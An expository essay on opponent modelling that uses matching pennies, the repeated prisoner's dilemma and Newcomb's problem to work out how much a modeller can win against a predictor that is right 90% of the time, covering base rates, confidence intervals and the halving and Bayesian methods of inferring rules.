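# Modelling an opponent's decision rule from partial behaviour, and how far a predictor that is right 90% of the time can be exploited

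## Predictors, opponents and three games for testing them

Opponent modelling means predicting another player's next move from their behaviour so far, and choosing one's own move accordingly. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on it, and the name comes from early research on competitive games such as chess. In a special case, the opponent is itself a predictor, and its move is a forecast of what the other side will choose.

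Suppose a computer program guesses which of two buttons a person will press, and 90 of its 100 guesses about earlier players were right. A newcomer has seen 40 of those guesses and the presses that followed, but she cannot read the program's code. She may now bet $1 a round against the program, winning if its next guess is wrong and losing if it is right. Can she learn enough from the 40 guesses to come out ahead, and if so, by how much?

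### Rules, histories and models

The person placing the bets is the modeller, who tries to learn how the other side chooses and to profit from it. The program is the predictor, and its rule is the procedure that turns the information it has into a guess. A rule may be deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same move, or random, so that the history fixes only the probability of each move. Albrecht and Stone's (2017) survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, covers both cases with P(a | H), the probability that the opponent takes action a after history H. Under a deterministic rule, each history gives one action a probability of 1.

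The history of play is the list of moves that each side has made so far. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, define a strategy as a function that takes the two players' histories and returns the next action. "Rule" has the same meaning here. An opponent that learns therefore also has a rule, which is its learning procedure, though this may use the whole history whereas a simpler rule would use only the last round.

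A model is also a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the opponent, usually its next move. The modeller hopes that the model matches the opponent's decision rule, at least in the situations that will come up.

A predictor's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right. It is always specific to a particular population of players, and it can differ between the choices those players make. A program that gets 90 out of 100 predictions right may do much worse when players press one button than when they press the other.

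### Matching pennies

The button game is a version of matching pennies. In each round the modeller chooses heads or tails, and the predictor, without seeing the choice, names the side it expects. The modeller wins $1 if its choice differs from the prediction and loses $1 if the two agree. (Fortnow and Whang's version has the first player win by matching, which changes nothing but the labels.) The modeller's payoffs are:

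| | Prediction: heads | Prediction: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller chooses heads | −$1 | +$1 |
| Modeller chooses tails | +$1 | −$1 |

A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given move or rule. If the predictor names heads 60% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the best response is to choose tails every round. The modeller then wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, an average gain of 20 cents a round.

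The modeller can also protect itself without knowing anything about the predictor by randomising, for example by tossing a fair coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor will then be right half the time on average, whatever its rule, and the modeller will break even. The predictor can also guarantee breaking even on average by tossing its own coin. Neither side can guarantee more than this, so the value of the game is $0. The value of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, is the average payoff that each side can guarantee itself.

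A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. But equilibrium play does not adapt to the opponent. The same paper notes that it seems foolish to keep playing Paper only a third of the time against someone who has played Rock in each of the first thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) measures the payoff forgone by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by countering the strategy perfectly. The predictor that names heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 20 cents a round.

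Exploiting an opponent means earning more than the modeller could guarantee without knowing anything about that opponent. In matching pennies, this is an average of more than $0. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012), a paper on poker, uses the same standard when it states that human players and even the best programs have weaknesses that let an opponent earn more than the equilibrium value. Safe exploitation is a narrower aim. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes it as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

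A modeller outwits a predictor by making a choice that the predictor gets wrong in a way that benefits the modeller. Outwitting concerns a single prediction, while exploiting concerns average results. Someone who chooses by coin toss in matching pennies outwits the predictor in about half the rounds but does not exploit it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners, each of whom can keep silent or inform on the other. Fortnow and Whang use the following payoffs, in which the first number goes to the modeller and the second to the opponent:

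| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Modeller defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the opponent cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The repeated game is different because the same two players meet in every round, and the opponent's later moves can depend on the modeller's earlier ones. Each player's score in the repeated game is its average payoff per round over many rounds.

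Fortnow and Whang point out that, unlike in matching pennies, the most the modeller can earn in a round here depends on the opponent's move. The modeller can earn as much as 4 when the opponent cooperates, but at most 1 when it defects. The opponent can therefore reward or punish what the modeller did earlier. In matching pennies the modeller can win at most $1 whichever side the predictor names, so a predictor can't punish a modeller that can foresee its moves.

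Grim trigger, a well-known rule for this game, cooperates as long as the other player has always cooperated (Dvorak 2020). It doesn't need a long memory, since it can run as a finite automaton, a rule with a fixed number of internal states, each of which specifies a move and the state to enter next. Grim trigger needs two states. It starts in one that cooperates and switches permanently to one that defects the first time the other player defects. Fortnow and Whang use the term "vengeful" for rules like this, which may punish a player forever for something done early on.

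The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, since both players do better with payoffs of 3 each than with 1 each, so it has no value in the strict sense. A modeller that always defects still receives at least 1 in every round, and exploiting the opponent means averaging more than that. Exploitation in this sense does not have to harm the opponent. If a modeller recognises grim trigger and cooperates with it throughout, both average 3.

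### Newcomb's problem

The third game came from a physicist, William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in 1969. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is two-boxing. Before the choice, a predictor has forecast it. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in the opaque box, and if the forecast was two-boxing, it left the box empty. The player knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results:

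| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out several conditions of Newcomb's problem that usually go unstated. The predictor examines the player and then fills the boxes, and nobody can change their contents afterwards. The player then has ample time to think, and may reach a different view from the one they held when examined. Each player cares only about the money from this one episode, so probably nobody plays twice. A modeller therefore cannot build up its own history with the predictor, as it could in the two repeated games, and has to rely on what happened to other people.

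Writers differ on how accurate the predictor is. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, it is a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Omega has become the usual name for a highly accurate predictor. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) describe a predictor that has been right 90% of the time.

The predictor can err in two ways, and only one benefits the player. A player who takes both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing leaves with $1,001,000, which is what outwitting the predictor means in this game. A player who takes one box after a forecast of two-boxing leaves with nothing. Taking both boxes guarantees at least $1,000.

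Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice. Evidential decision theory ranks each option by its expected results, using the probability of each state of the world given that one chooses that option. It recommends one-boxing because the predictor has probably forecast a one-boxer's choice and put the million in the box.

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would cause, so a state the choice cannot influence has the same probability under every option. It recommends two-boxing because the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

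Schmidtz and Wright calculate the evidential expected payoffs for a predictor that is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. For the causal calculation, let p be the probability that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on which calculation a rational player should follow.

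### Three kinds of partial evidence

The newcomer at the start had seen forty of a hundred guesses. A record can fail to reveal a rule because it is too short, because parts of it are hidden, or because some situations never came up, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The familiar difficulty is a short record of play. If the button program looks at a player's last five presses, there are 32 possible patterns, and forty observed guesses supply on average little more than one example of each. Albrecht and Stone note that if a rule depends on the past n observations and each can take m values, a modeller may have to estimate up to mⁿ separate sets of probabilities. Luck adds to the difficulty, because a modeller that merely tosses a coin through forty rounds of matching pennies will finish at least $6 ahead about one time in five, which could easily be mistaken for skill. Southey and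 colleagues faced both problems in Texas hold'em poker, a game with about 10¹⁸ states, where a program playing a human may have no more than two or three hundred hands to learn from.

Hidden moves are different because the opponent acted, but the modeller could not see what it did or what it was responding to. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the standard example from poker. If one player bets and the other calls, both show their cards. If the other folds, the folded card stays face down, so the modeller knows that the opponent folded but not what it folded. Such missing rounds are seldom a random sample. An opponent that folds weak cards and calls with strong ones shows mostly strong ones, so a modeller that counted only the cards it saw would misjudge how the opponent plays. The same problem may affect the newcomer, who never saw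 sixty of the guesses. If the forty she saw were chosen at random, she has only lost some data, but if the program's owner picked them, they may mislead her.

Ganzfried observes that even when every move is visible, a player does not learn what the opponent would have done at a point that play did not reach. Suppose both sides cooperate in every one of a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent may be following grim trigger, or it may cooperate no matter what. Both rules produce the same record, and another thousand rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them, but the best responses to them differ. Against the unconditional cooperator, the modeller should always defect and collect 4 a round. Against grim trigger, always defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every round after that, when steady cooperation would have earned 3 a round.

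Mistakes of this sort can last indefinitely. In the equilibrium that Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. Beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong, because no player sees anything to contradict them. The modeller in the prisoner's dilemma could settle the question by defecting once, but Albrecht and Stone warn that such exploratory moves can change the opponent's behaviour in unintended ways. Against grim trigger, one defection would show the modeller how the opponent responds, but the opponent would then defect for the rest of the game.

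### The order of the job

To profit from a rule it cannot see, a modeller must first work out what a predictor's record of, say, 90% means and how much it leaves to win. If there is something to win, the modeller can then fit a model to the moves it has observed. If those moves leave gaps, it must decide whether filling them justifies the losses from probing. It must also allow for an opponent that is adapting to it, and limit its losses in case the model is wrong. People and animals have tried all this against real predictors, and their results test the theory. Newcomb's problem adds a complication, because the player chooses only once and the predictor has already studied the player.

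## What a record of 90% means and how much it leaves to win

The button program was right on 90 of its 100 guesses about earlier players. A newcomer who plays the way they did can expect to win 10 of every 100 bets, for an average loss of $0.80 a round. Whether she can do better depends on who those players were and what the program used to make its guesses, neither of which can be inferred from the 90% figure.

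### Accuracy depends on who is playing

A predictor that beats most people may do no better than chance against one of them. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a program he wrote for a class at Berkeley that guessed whether a person would type "f" or "d" next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time for most people who tried it, because people who mean to type at random alternate too often and fall into other patterns. One student held the program to exactly 50% and, when Aaronson asked how, said he had just used his free will. At $1 a round, most players would have lost $0.40 to $0.60 a round on average, and that student would have broken even.

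The information theorist Claude Shannon described one of the earliest machines of this kind in a 1953 memo. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that a person moved a lever left or right, and the machine scored a point if it had guessed the direction. It searched for certain patterns in the person's moves and stored any it found. Eight internal states were enough, according to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, because people find it so hard to behave randomly. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat the machine. Aaronson was less successful against his own program, although he knew exactly how it worked. A modeller can therefore reach the ceiling on winnings only by carrying out the best response without error.

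A predictor's accuracy can depend on the stakes as well as the players. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines putting one cent in the transparent box and gradually raising the amount to $100 million. Almost everyone would take only the opaque box at first and switch to taking both at some point. Near that point, small influences can change a person's decision, so a predictor may do much worse. A record of 90% with $1,000 in the transparent box might not carry over to a game with $400,000 in it.

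Most records also come from people who were not trying to beat the predictor, or who were trying without any model of its rule. In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky asked 40 people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas and then gave them a version of Newcomb's problem played for points. The participants heard only at that stage that a program from MIT had been analysing their answers to predict this last choice. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have picked out 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks the true figures are probably lower, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. A bigger limitation for a modeller is that nobody had a reason to disguise their earlier answers. Someone who knew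 the rule could have answered like a one-boxer and then taken both boxes, and the 70% and 71% don't show how the rule would have done against that person.

Telling players how accurate the predictor is may change its accuracy. Neal considers a population in which players who are told 70% behave so that no predictor of the kind in use could exceed 65%, players who are told 65% lower the limit to 60%, and so on. He expects that some figure high enough to matter would still be accurate after players were told it, but he treats this as a question for experiment.

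A predictor's accuracy across a population may not apply to a particular member. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whom Neal cites, separated beliefs about a randomly selected player from beliefs about the player who is now deciding. Neal observes that if a predictor predicts 90% of people correctly, a player may suspect that some unusual trait puts them among the other 10%. That is much harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. The suspicion is reasonable for a player who models the predictor, because few earlier players will have studied its record before choosing.

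### What a hundred guesses can establish

Even if the newcomer is a typical player, 90 correct guesses out of 100 do not show that the program's long-run accuracy is exactly 90%. A common way to find the plausible range is to keep every long-run accuracy p that satisfies

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation in 100 guesses. The multiplier 1.96 gives a range that covers the true figure in about 95% of such calculations. Solving for p gives roughly 83% to 94%. An ordinary player would lose about $0.65 a round at the bottom of this range and $0.89 at the top.

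The range widens as the record shrinks. If the program was right on 36 of the 40 guesses the newcomer saw, the same calculation gives 77% to 96%. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. Omega is usually described as having made 100 correct predictions out of 100, which is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 96%.

These calculations treat the guesses as independent trials. If the 100 guesses were about five people, with 20 rounds each, the record would contain much less information about how well the program would predict a sixth person. The range is also wider for any choice that few players make. If a record had 90 one-boxers and ten two-boxers, and the predictor guessed nine of the ten two-boxers correctly, its long-run accuracy on two-boxers could be from 60% to 98%.

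### The base-rate trap

A predictor can score 90% without any skill. If 90% of the people who face Newcomb's problem take one box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody will be right 90% of the time, though it will be wrong about every two-boxer.

Let b be the share of players who take one box, R₁ the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy on two-boxers. Its overall accuracy is

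b × R₁ + (1 − b) × R₂.

For the predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A predictor that correctly forecasts 90% of each group also scores 0.9, whatever the value of b.

The distinction goes back to Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978), which first appeared in 1975. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to refer to overall accuracy and argued that the problem then has no definite solution, because the evidential calculation needs R₁ and R₂. Neal replies that it is natural to require equal accuracy on both groups, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. This works in a thought experiment, where the figures can be stipulated, but a modeller with a real record needs the accuracy for each group.

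Neal also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that a 90% predictor is easy to explain. Stalnaker assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be right about 90% of the time. He later accepted that he had been wrong about what people do, but the method would have that record if about 90% of people took both boxes.

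Against a predictor that always makes the same forecast, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory already does. If the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, the opaque box is always full, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If it always forecasts two-boxing, the opaque box is always empty, so one-boxers get $0 and two-boxers get $1,000.

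More generally, one-boxing has an evidential expected payoff of R₁ × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has (1 − R₂) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R₁ + R₂ > 1.001.

This condition does not include overall accuracy. A predictor that gives everyone the same forecast has R₁ + R₂ = 1, so it just fails the condition, however accurate it is. Statisticians judge medical tests by Youden's index, which is the same sum minus 1, because a test that declares everybody healthy is nearly always right about a rare disease but detects no cases.

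In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of the participants took one box, so forecasting one-boxing for everyone would have been right 65% of the time. The rule that the psychologists found afterwards was right about 70% of the time, which looks only slightly better, but its two accuracies sum to 1.41. Shafir and Tversky gave their participants the imaginary program's record separately for each choice, which is more useful. Of those who chose only the opaque box, 92% had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. This makes R₁ 92% and R₂ 83%.

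The button game has the same problem. If earlier players pressed heads 90% of the time, a program that always predicts heads has a 90% record against them, but anyone who notices can win every round by pressing tails.

### Mechanisms that all score 90%

We can spot a predictor that makes the same forecast every time by checking its accuracy for each choice separately, but skilled predictors can still work in very different ways.

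The program might apply a fixed rule to moves that the modeller can also see. It guesses from the recent presses, but in one round in ten, chosen at random, it names the side opposite its guess. Against players who always follow the pattern the rule expects, this program is right 90% of the time.

Another program might observe the choice itself, for instance by using a camera to detect which way the player's finger is starting to move, and misread the movement one time in ten. Neal mentions a proposal by the philosopher Peter Slezak to base predictions on brain recordings, which can show a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal rejects this for Newcomb's problem because it leaves the player less than half a second to think after the prediction, but it would work for a button game.

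A program can get the same score by sorting people into types. It uses some trait to classify each player as a heads person or a tails person, and it predicts that side in every round. If nine in ten members of each type always press their expected side and the tenth always presses the other, the program is right 90% of the time. Neal has worked out how a predictor could use types this way in Newcomb's problem.

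Finally, a program may have a good rule that fails in particular cases. Suppose the players take a break after every ten rounds. The program is right in every round except the first after a break, when it predicts that the player will press the same side as last time and the player always presses the other. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is Omega Impossible?* describes a predictor for Newcomb's problem that asks people what they will do and believes their answers. It may well do better than chance because some people are honest, but a player can defeat it by promising to take one box and then taking both.

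### What the errors reveal

The mechanisms differ in where their errors fall. To separate a history rule from a reading of the choice, a modeller can compare rounds that had the same history but in which players pressed different buttons. Say there were 20 such rounds, with ten presses of heads and ten of tails, and the history rule favours heads. The program will name heads in about nine rounds of each group, because its guess has no connection with the press except through the history. If the program reads the choice, it will name heads in about nine of the ten heads rounds and only one of the ten tails rounds. In symbols, a history rule satisfies

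P(guess | history, press) = P(guess | history),

and a reading of the choice does not.

The comparison requires players who depart from their usual patterns, and a record of 90% may contain very few of them. If every earlier player always did what the history rule predicted, the rule and the reading would produce the same statistics, however long the records were. The cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma presented the same difficulty, since none of them had tested the opponent by defecting. The newcomer's prospects depend on which of the two programs she faces, and she may not be able to tell from the play of unsuspecting people.

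Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, find the same ambiguity in the words "accurate predictor", which fit two different games. In one, the predictor fixes P(g | y), the probability of each prediction g given the choice y, and the player decides only how likely each choice is. In the other, the predictor fixes P(g), and the player chooses independently of the prediction, so the player can change the predictor's accuracy. For example, if the predictor forecasts one-boxing 90% of the time regardless of what the player does, it will be right about a determined one-boxer 90% of the time and about a determined two-boxer 10% of the time.

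Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once, and they argue that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because its statement does not specify which game is meant. They also point out that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, because the two games conflict at almost any error rate. But a modeller who has identified the game still needs the accuracy to work out how much they can win.

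When the predictor sorts people into types, its errors are concentrated on particular people. If the 100 guesses cover ten rounds with each of ten players, random noise will produce about one error per player, but sorting can put all ten errors on a single player who does not fit their type. A blind spot concentrates the errors in a particular situation, so all ten would come straight after a break.

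An accurate predictor makes few errors to study. Forty guesses at 90% contain about four. If four of the 40 rounds followed a break and the errors were exactly those four, the chance of that match by luck would be 1 in 91,390. This is strong evidence if the newcomer suspected the breaks beforehand, but much weaker if they noticed the breaks only after looking through hundreds of other possible patterns.

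### Ceilings in matching pennies

The modeller gains $1 for each round it wins and loses $1 for each round it loses, so if it wins a share w of the rounds, it gains 2w − 1 dollars a round on average. An ordinary player with w = 0.1 therefore loses an average of $0.80 a round. Choosing by a hidden coin toss makes w = 0.5, provided the predictor does not read the resulting press.

A modeller who knows the noisy history rule can work out the program's likely guess from the history and press the other button. The program makes the expected guess nine times in ten, so w = 0.9 and the modeller gains $0.80 a round, as much as the naive player loses.

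A fully known rule of this kind leaves the modeller at least $0.80 per round to win. If the program reverses its guess at random in a share e of rounds, the modeller can win at most 1 − 2e dollars per round on average. A program with e above 10% could not be right 90% of the time against anybody in the long run, so e is at most 10%. It may even be zero, if the program always announced the guess its rule produced and the errors came from players who broke their own patterns one time in ten. The record would still be 90%, but a modeller who knew the rule would win $1 every round.

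So a more accurate history rule is more profitable for someone who knows it. If the rule's long-run accuracy is 99%, that person can win at least $0.98 a round. A program that guesses by tossing a fair coin is right only half the time and leaves nothing to win, because nobody can foresee its guesses. High accuracy against ordinary players shows both that they are predictable and that the program's guesses are not purely random.

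None of this helps if the program predicts from a noisy reading of the modeller's choice. It predicts heads nine times in ten when the modeller presses heads, and tails nine times in ten when the modeller presses tails. Either button, or any mixture of the two, wins 10% of the time, so the modeller loses $0.80 a round on average, even with the program's complete source code. Tossing a coin does not help if the program reads the press that the coin selects. The modeller can break even only by tossing the coin after the reading or by declining to bet.

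Against a program that sorts people, the newcomer needs to know her own type. The program names the same side in every round, so after seeing one guess she can win $1 a round by pressing the other button. Even before that, her inclination is some evidence of her type. If the two types are equally common and she feels inclined to press heads, there is a 90% chance that the program has classed her as a heads person. Pressing tails therefore has an expected gain of $0.80, as long as the trait the program used to classify her is unrelated to her tendency to reverse her inclinations.

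A modeller that knows only a blind spot gains less from it. It can win $1 in the one round in ten that follows a break and toss a hidden coin in the other nine, for an average of $0.10 a round. If it is allowed to take a break whenever it likes, it can play every round in the blind spot and average $1. A modeller that knows the whole rule can also average $1, because it can foresee every guess.

### Ceilings in Newcomb's problem

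At 90% accuracy, the evidential expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R₁ + R₂ > 1.001, so if the predictor is equally accurate on one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Uncertainty about the record therefore makes little difference to the evidential recommendation. The expected payoffs are $830,000 and $171,000 at 83%, and $940,000 and $61,000 at 94%. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates them in pounds for a player who is 95% confident in the prediction, and gets £950,000 and £51,000.

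The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the opaque box may hold M dollars and the transparent box holds K, the threshold is (M + K)/2M. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses boxes of $10 and $1 and a being that predicts choices precisely. The threshold for those boxes is 55%, and with a predictor right only 80% of the time, one-boxing would be worth $8 on average and two-boxing $3.

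Philosophers have disagreed about how far above the threshold a predictor must be for the problem to be interesting. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although one-boxing then has an evidential expected payoff of $600,000 and two-boxing only $401,000. Neal thinks many people would still take one box. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue for one-boxing on the grounds that it has the better average return when the predictor is right 95% of the time, and Neal points out that this argument works equally well at 51%.

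All these figures are averages for groups of one-boxers and two-boxers, so they don't show that a player whose boxes are already filled would gain by switching groups. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the causal theorist's comparison with air travel, in which business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the million was already in the opaque box of each one-boxer who won it, and each could have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

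Both sides can agree that outwitting the predictor is worth little in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who does it leaves with only $1,000 more than a one-boxer whom the predictor forecast correctly, whereas in matching pennies it turns a loss of $1 into a gain of $1. In Newcomb's problem, it is therefore far more important that the predictor forecasts one-boxing than that it is wrong.

A player might plan to look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes. Let q be the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a sincere one-boxer, and q − d the chance that it does so for the planner. The sincere one-boxer expects q × $1,000,000, and the planner expects (q − d) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The plan is therefore better on average only if it lowers the chance of a one-boxing forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points (d < 0.001). A drop from 90% to 89% would cost the planner $10,000 on average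 to gain $1,000. If the predictor detected the plan as reliably as it detects ordinary two-boxing, the chance would fall to 10%, and the planner would be $799,000 worse off on average.

No realistic record would be large enough to show that a plan is safe by this standard. An investigator would need to observe about 700,000 sincere one-boxers and as many planners to measure the difference between them to within 0.1 percentage points at a success rate of around 90%.

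This break-even point is closely related to the 50.05% threshold. Among ordinary players, the chance of a one-boxing forecast is R₁ for those who take one box and 1 − R₂ for those who take both. The difference is R₁ + R₂ − 1, and evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing exactly when it exceeds 0.001. Causal decision theory applies the same limit to a plan the player adopts before the examination, because the plan can affect the forecast. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the choice can't affect the forecast, so d is zero in the causal calculation and taking both boxes gains $1,000.

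How much a modeller can win in Newcomb's problem also depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it applies a rule with 10% noise to facts that were public before the choice. If those facts point to one-boxing, the opaque box is full with a probability of 90% whatever the player does next, so taking both boxes is worth $901,000 on average. If they point to two-boxing, taking both is worth $101,000 on average. A player whom the predictor has classed as a one-boxing type, or who has lied to a predictor that trusts what players say, can collect $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. But if the forecast matches the final choice 90% of the time, whatever the player chooses and however they decide, the best available average is $900,000, from taking only the opaque box.

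The table shows the most a modeller can win against each mechanism when they know how it works. The rule stays fixed throughout, and an ordinary player of matching pennies loses an average of $0.80 a round in every case.

| Mechanism behind the 90% | Where the errors fall | Ceiling in matching pennies, per round | Ceiling in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | On everyone who makes the rarer choice | +$1.00 | $1,001,000 if the forecast is one-boxing, $1,000 if it is two-boxing |
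| Fixed rule on public history, 10% noise | At random while players follow the expected pattern, and in nine rounds out of ten when they break it | +$0.80 | $901,000 if the history points to one-boxing, $101,000 if it points to two-boxing |
| Sorting into types | On the people who do not fit their type | +$1.00 once the modeller knows its type | $1,001,000 for a one-boxing type, $1,000 for a two-boxing type |
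| Good rule with a blind spot | In one recognisable situation | +$0.10 from the blind spot alone, +$1.00 if the modeller can stay in it or knows the whole rule | $1,001,000 for a player in the blind spot |
| Reading of the choice, 10% noise | At random, whatever the player does | −$0.80, or $0 with a coin tossed after the reading | $900,000 |

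## Fitting a model to the opponent's observed moves

If the button program follows a fixed rule based on past presses, a modeller who knows the rule can win at least $0.80 a round. The newcomer has to infer the rule from 40 guesses and the presses before them. She needs a list of candidate rules and a way to narrow it as guesses come in.

### Listing the candidates

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy call each candidate rule a type. The candidates may come from an expert on the game, from software that generates them from the game's description, or from records of earlier opponents. For the button program, one candidate might name the button the player pressed last, and another might name the button the player has pressed more often in the last five rounds.

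A candidate of this kind is a complete rule, so unlike a plain tally of past moves, it also predicts the opponent's moves in situations that have not come up yet.

The list of possible rules can grow quickly as the rules use more past presses. Two presses have four possible patterns, and a deterministic rule assigns heads or tails to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules that use only the last two presses. There are 2⁸ = 256 that use the last three, and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, that use the last five.

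### Striking out rules that err

Suppose the list contains N deterministic rules and one of them is the program's. In the halving algorithm, the modeller predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict. After seeing the program's guess, the modeller removes every rule that was wrong.

Each time the majority is wrong, the modeller eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. The true rule always stays on the list, so a modeller that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For a million rules, log₂ N is 19.9, so the limit is 19 mistakes, however long the game lasts. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs*, a 2024 paper, traces bounds of this kind to Nick Littlestone's work in 1988.

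In matching pennies, the modeller presses the button opposite the guess it predicts, so it loses a round only when its prediction is wrong. With a million candidates, it would win at least 81 of the first 100 rounds and finish at least $62 ahead.

Doubling the list adds only one possible mistake, so even a list of all 4.3 billion rules that use the last five presses has a limit of 32 mistakes, one for each pattern. With that list, the first time a pattern comes up, exactly half of the remaining rules predict heads and half predict tails, whatever the program did after other patterns, so the modeller is only filling in a table of 32 entries. A shorter list lets the modeller generalise from one pattern to another, but it may leave out the true rule.

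*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that halving needs a finite list of rules and that its computing time grows with the length of the list, since the modeller must consult every rule. The bound also depends on the modeller seeing the true situation in each round. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives an example in which people change their visible features in response to the classifier, and halving never stops making mistakes.

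### Weighing rules that are sometimes wrong

If the program reverses its guess at random in one round out of ten, halving will remove the true rule at the first reversal. One remedy is to reduce a rule's weight in the vote after each error instead of removing the rule. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives a bound for a modeller that knows the best rule will err at most k times. With a million rules and k = 4, the limit rises from 19 mistakes to 35. But random reversals continue throughout the game, so no fixed k will be large enough however long the game lasts.

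Bayesian updating suits this case better. The modeller gives each rule a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability that the rule assigned to each guess that the program actually made:

P(rule | history) ∝ P(rule) × P(guess 1 | rule) × P(guess 2 | rule) × …

Each factor also depends on the presses before that guess. Dividing by the total over all the rules makes the results sum to 1.

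Suppose the newcomer has two candidate rules and considers them equally likely. Rule A predicts the button that the player pressed last. Rule B does the same unless the player has just pressed the same button three times in a row, in which case it predicts the other button. Under both rules, the program reverses its guess at random 10% of the time.

In most rounds the two rules agree, so the guess is equally probable under both and the odds between them don't change. But after three presses of heads, the program names heads with 90% probability under rule A and 10% under rule B. Naming heads then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and naming tails divides them by 9.

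Two such rounds in A's favour make the odds 81 to 1, and three make them 729 to 1. If A is the true rule, one disagreement in ten goes the wrong way, so the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76.

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the modeller needs about 4.6/1.76 ≈ 2.6 disagreements, or roughly three.

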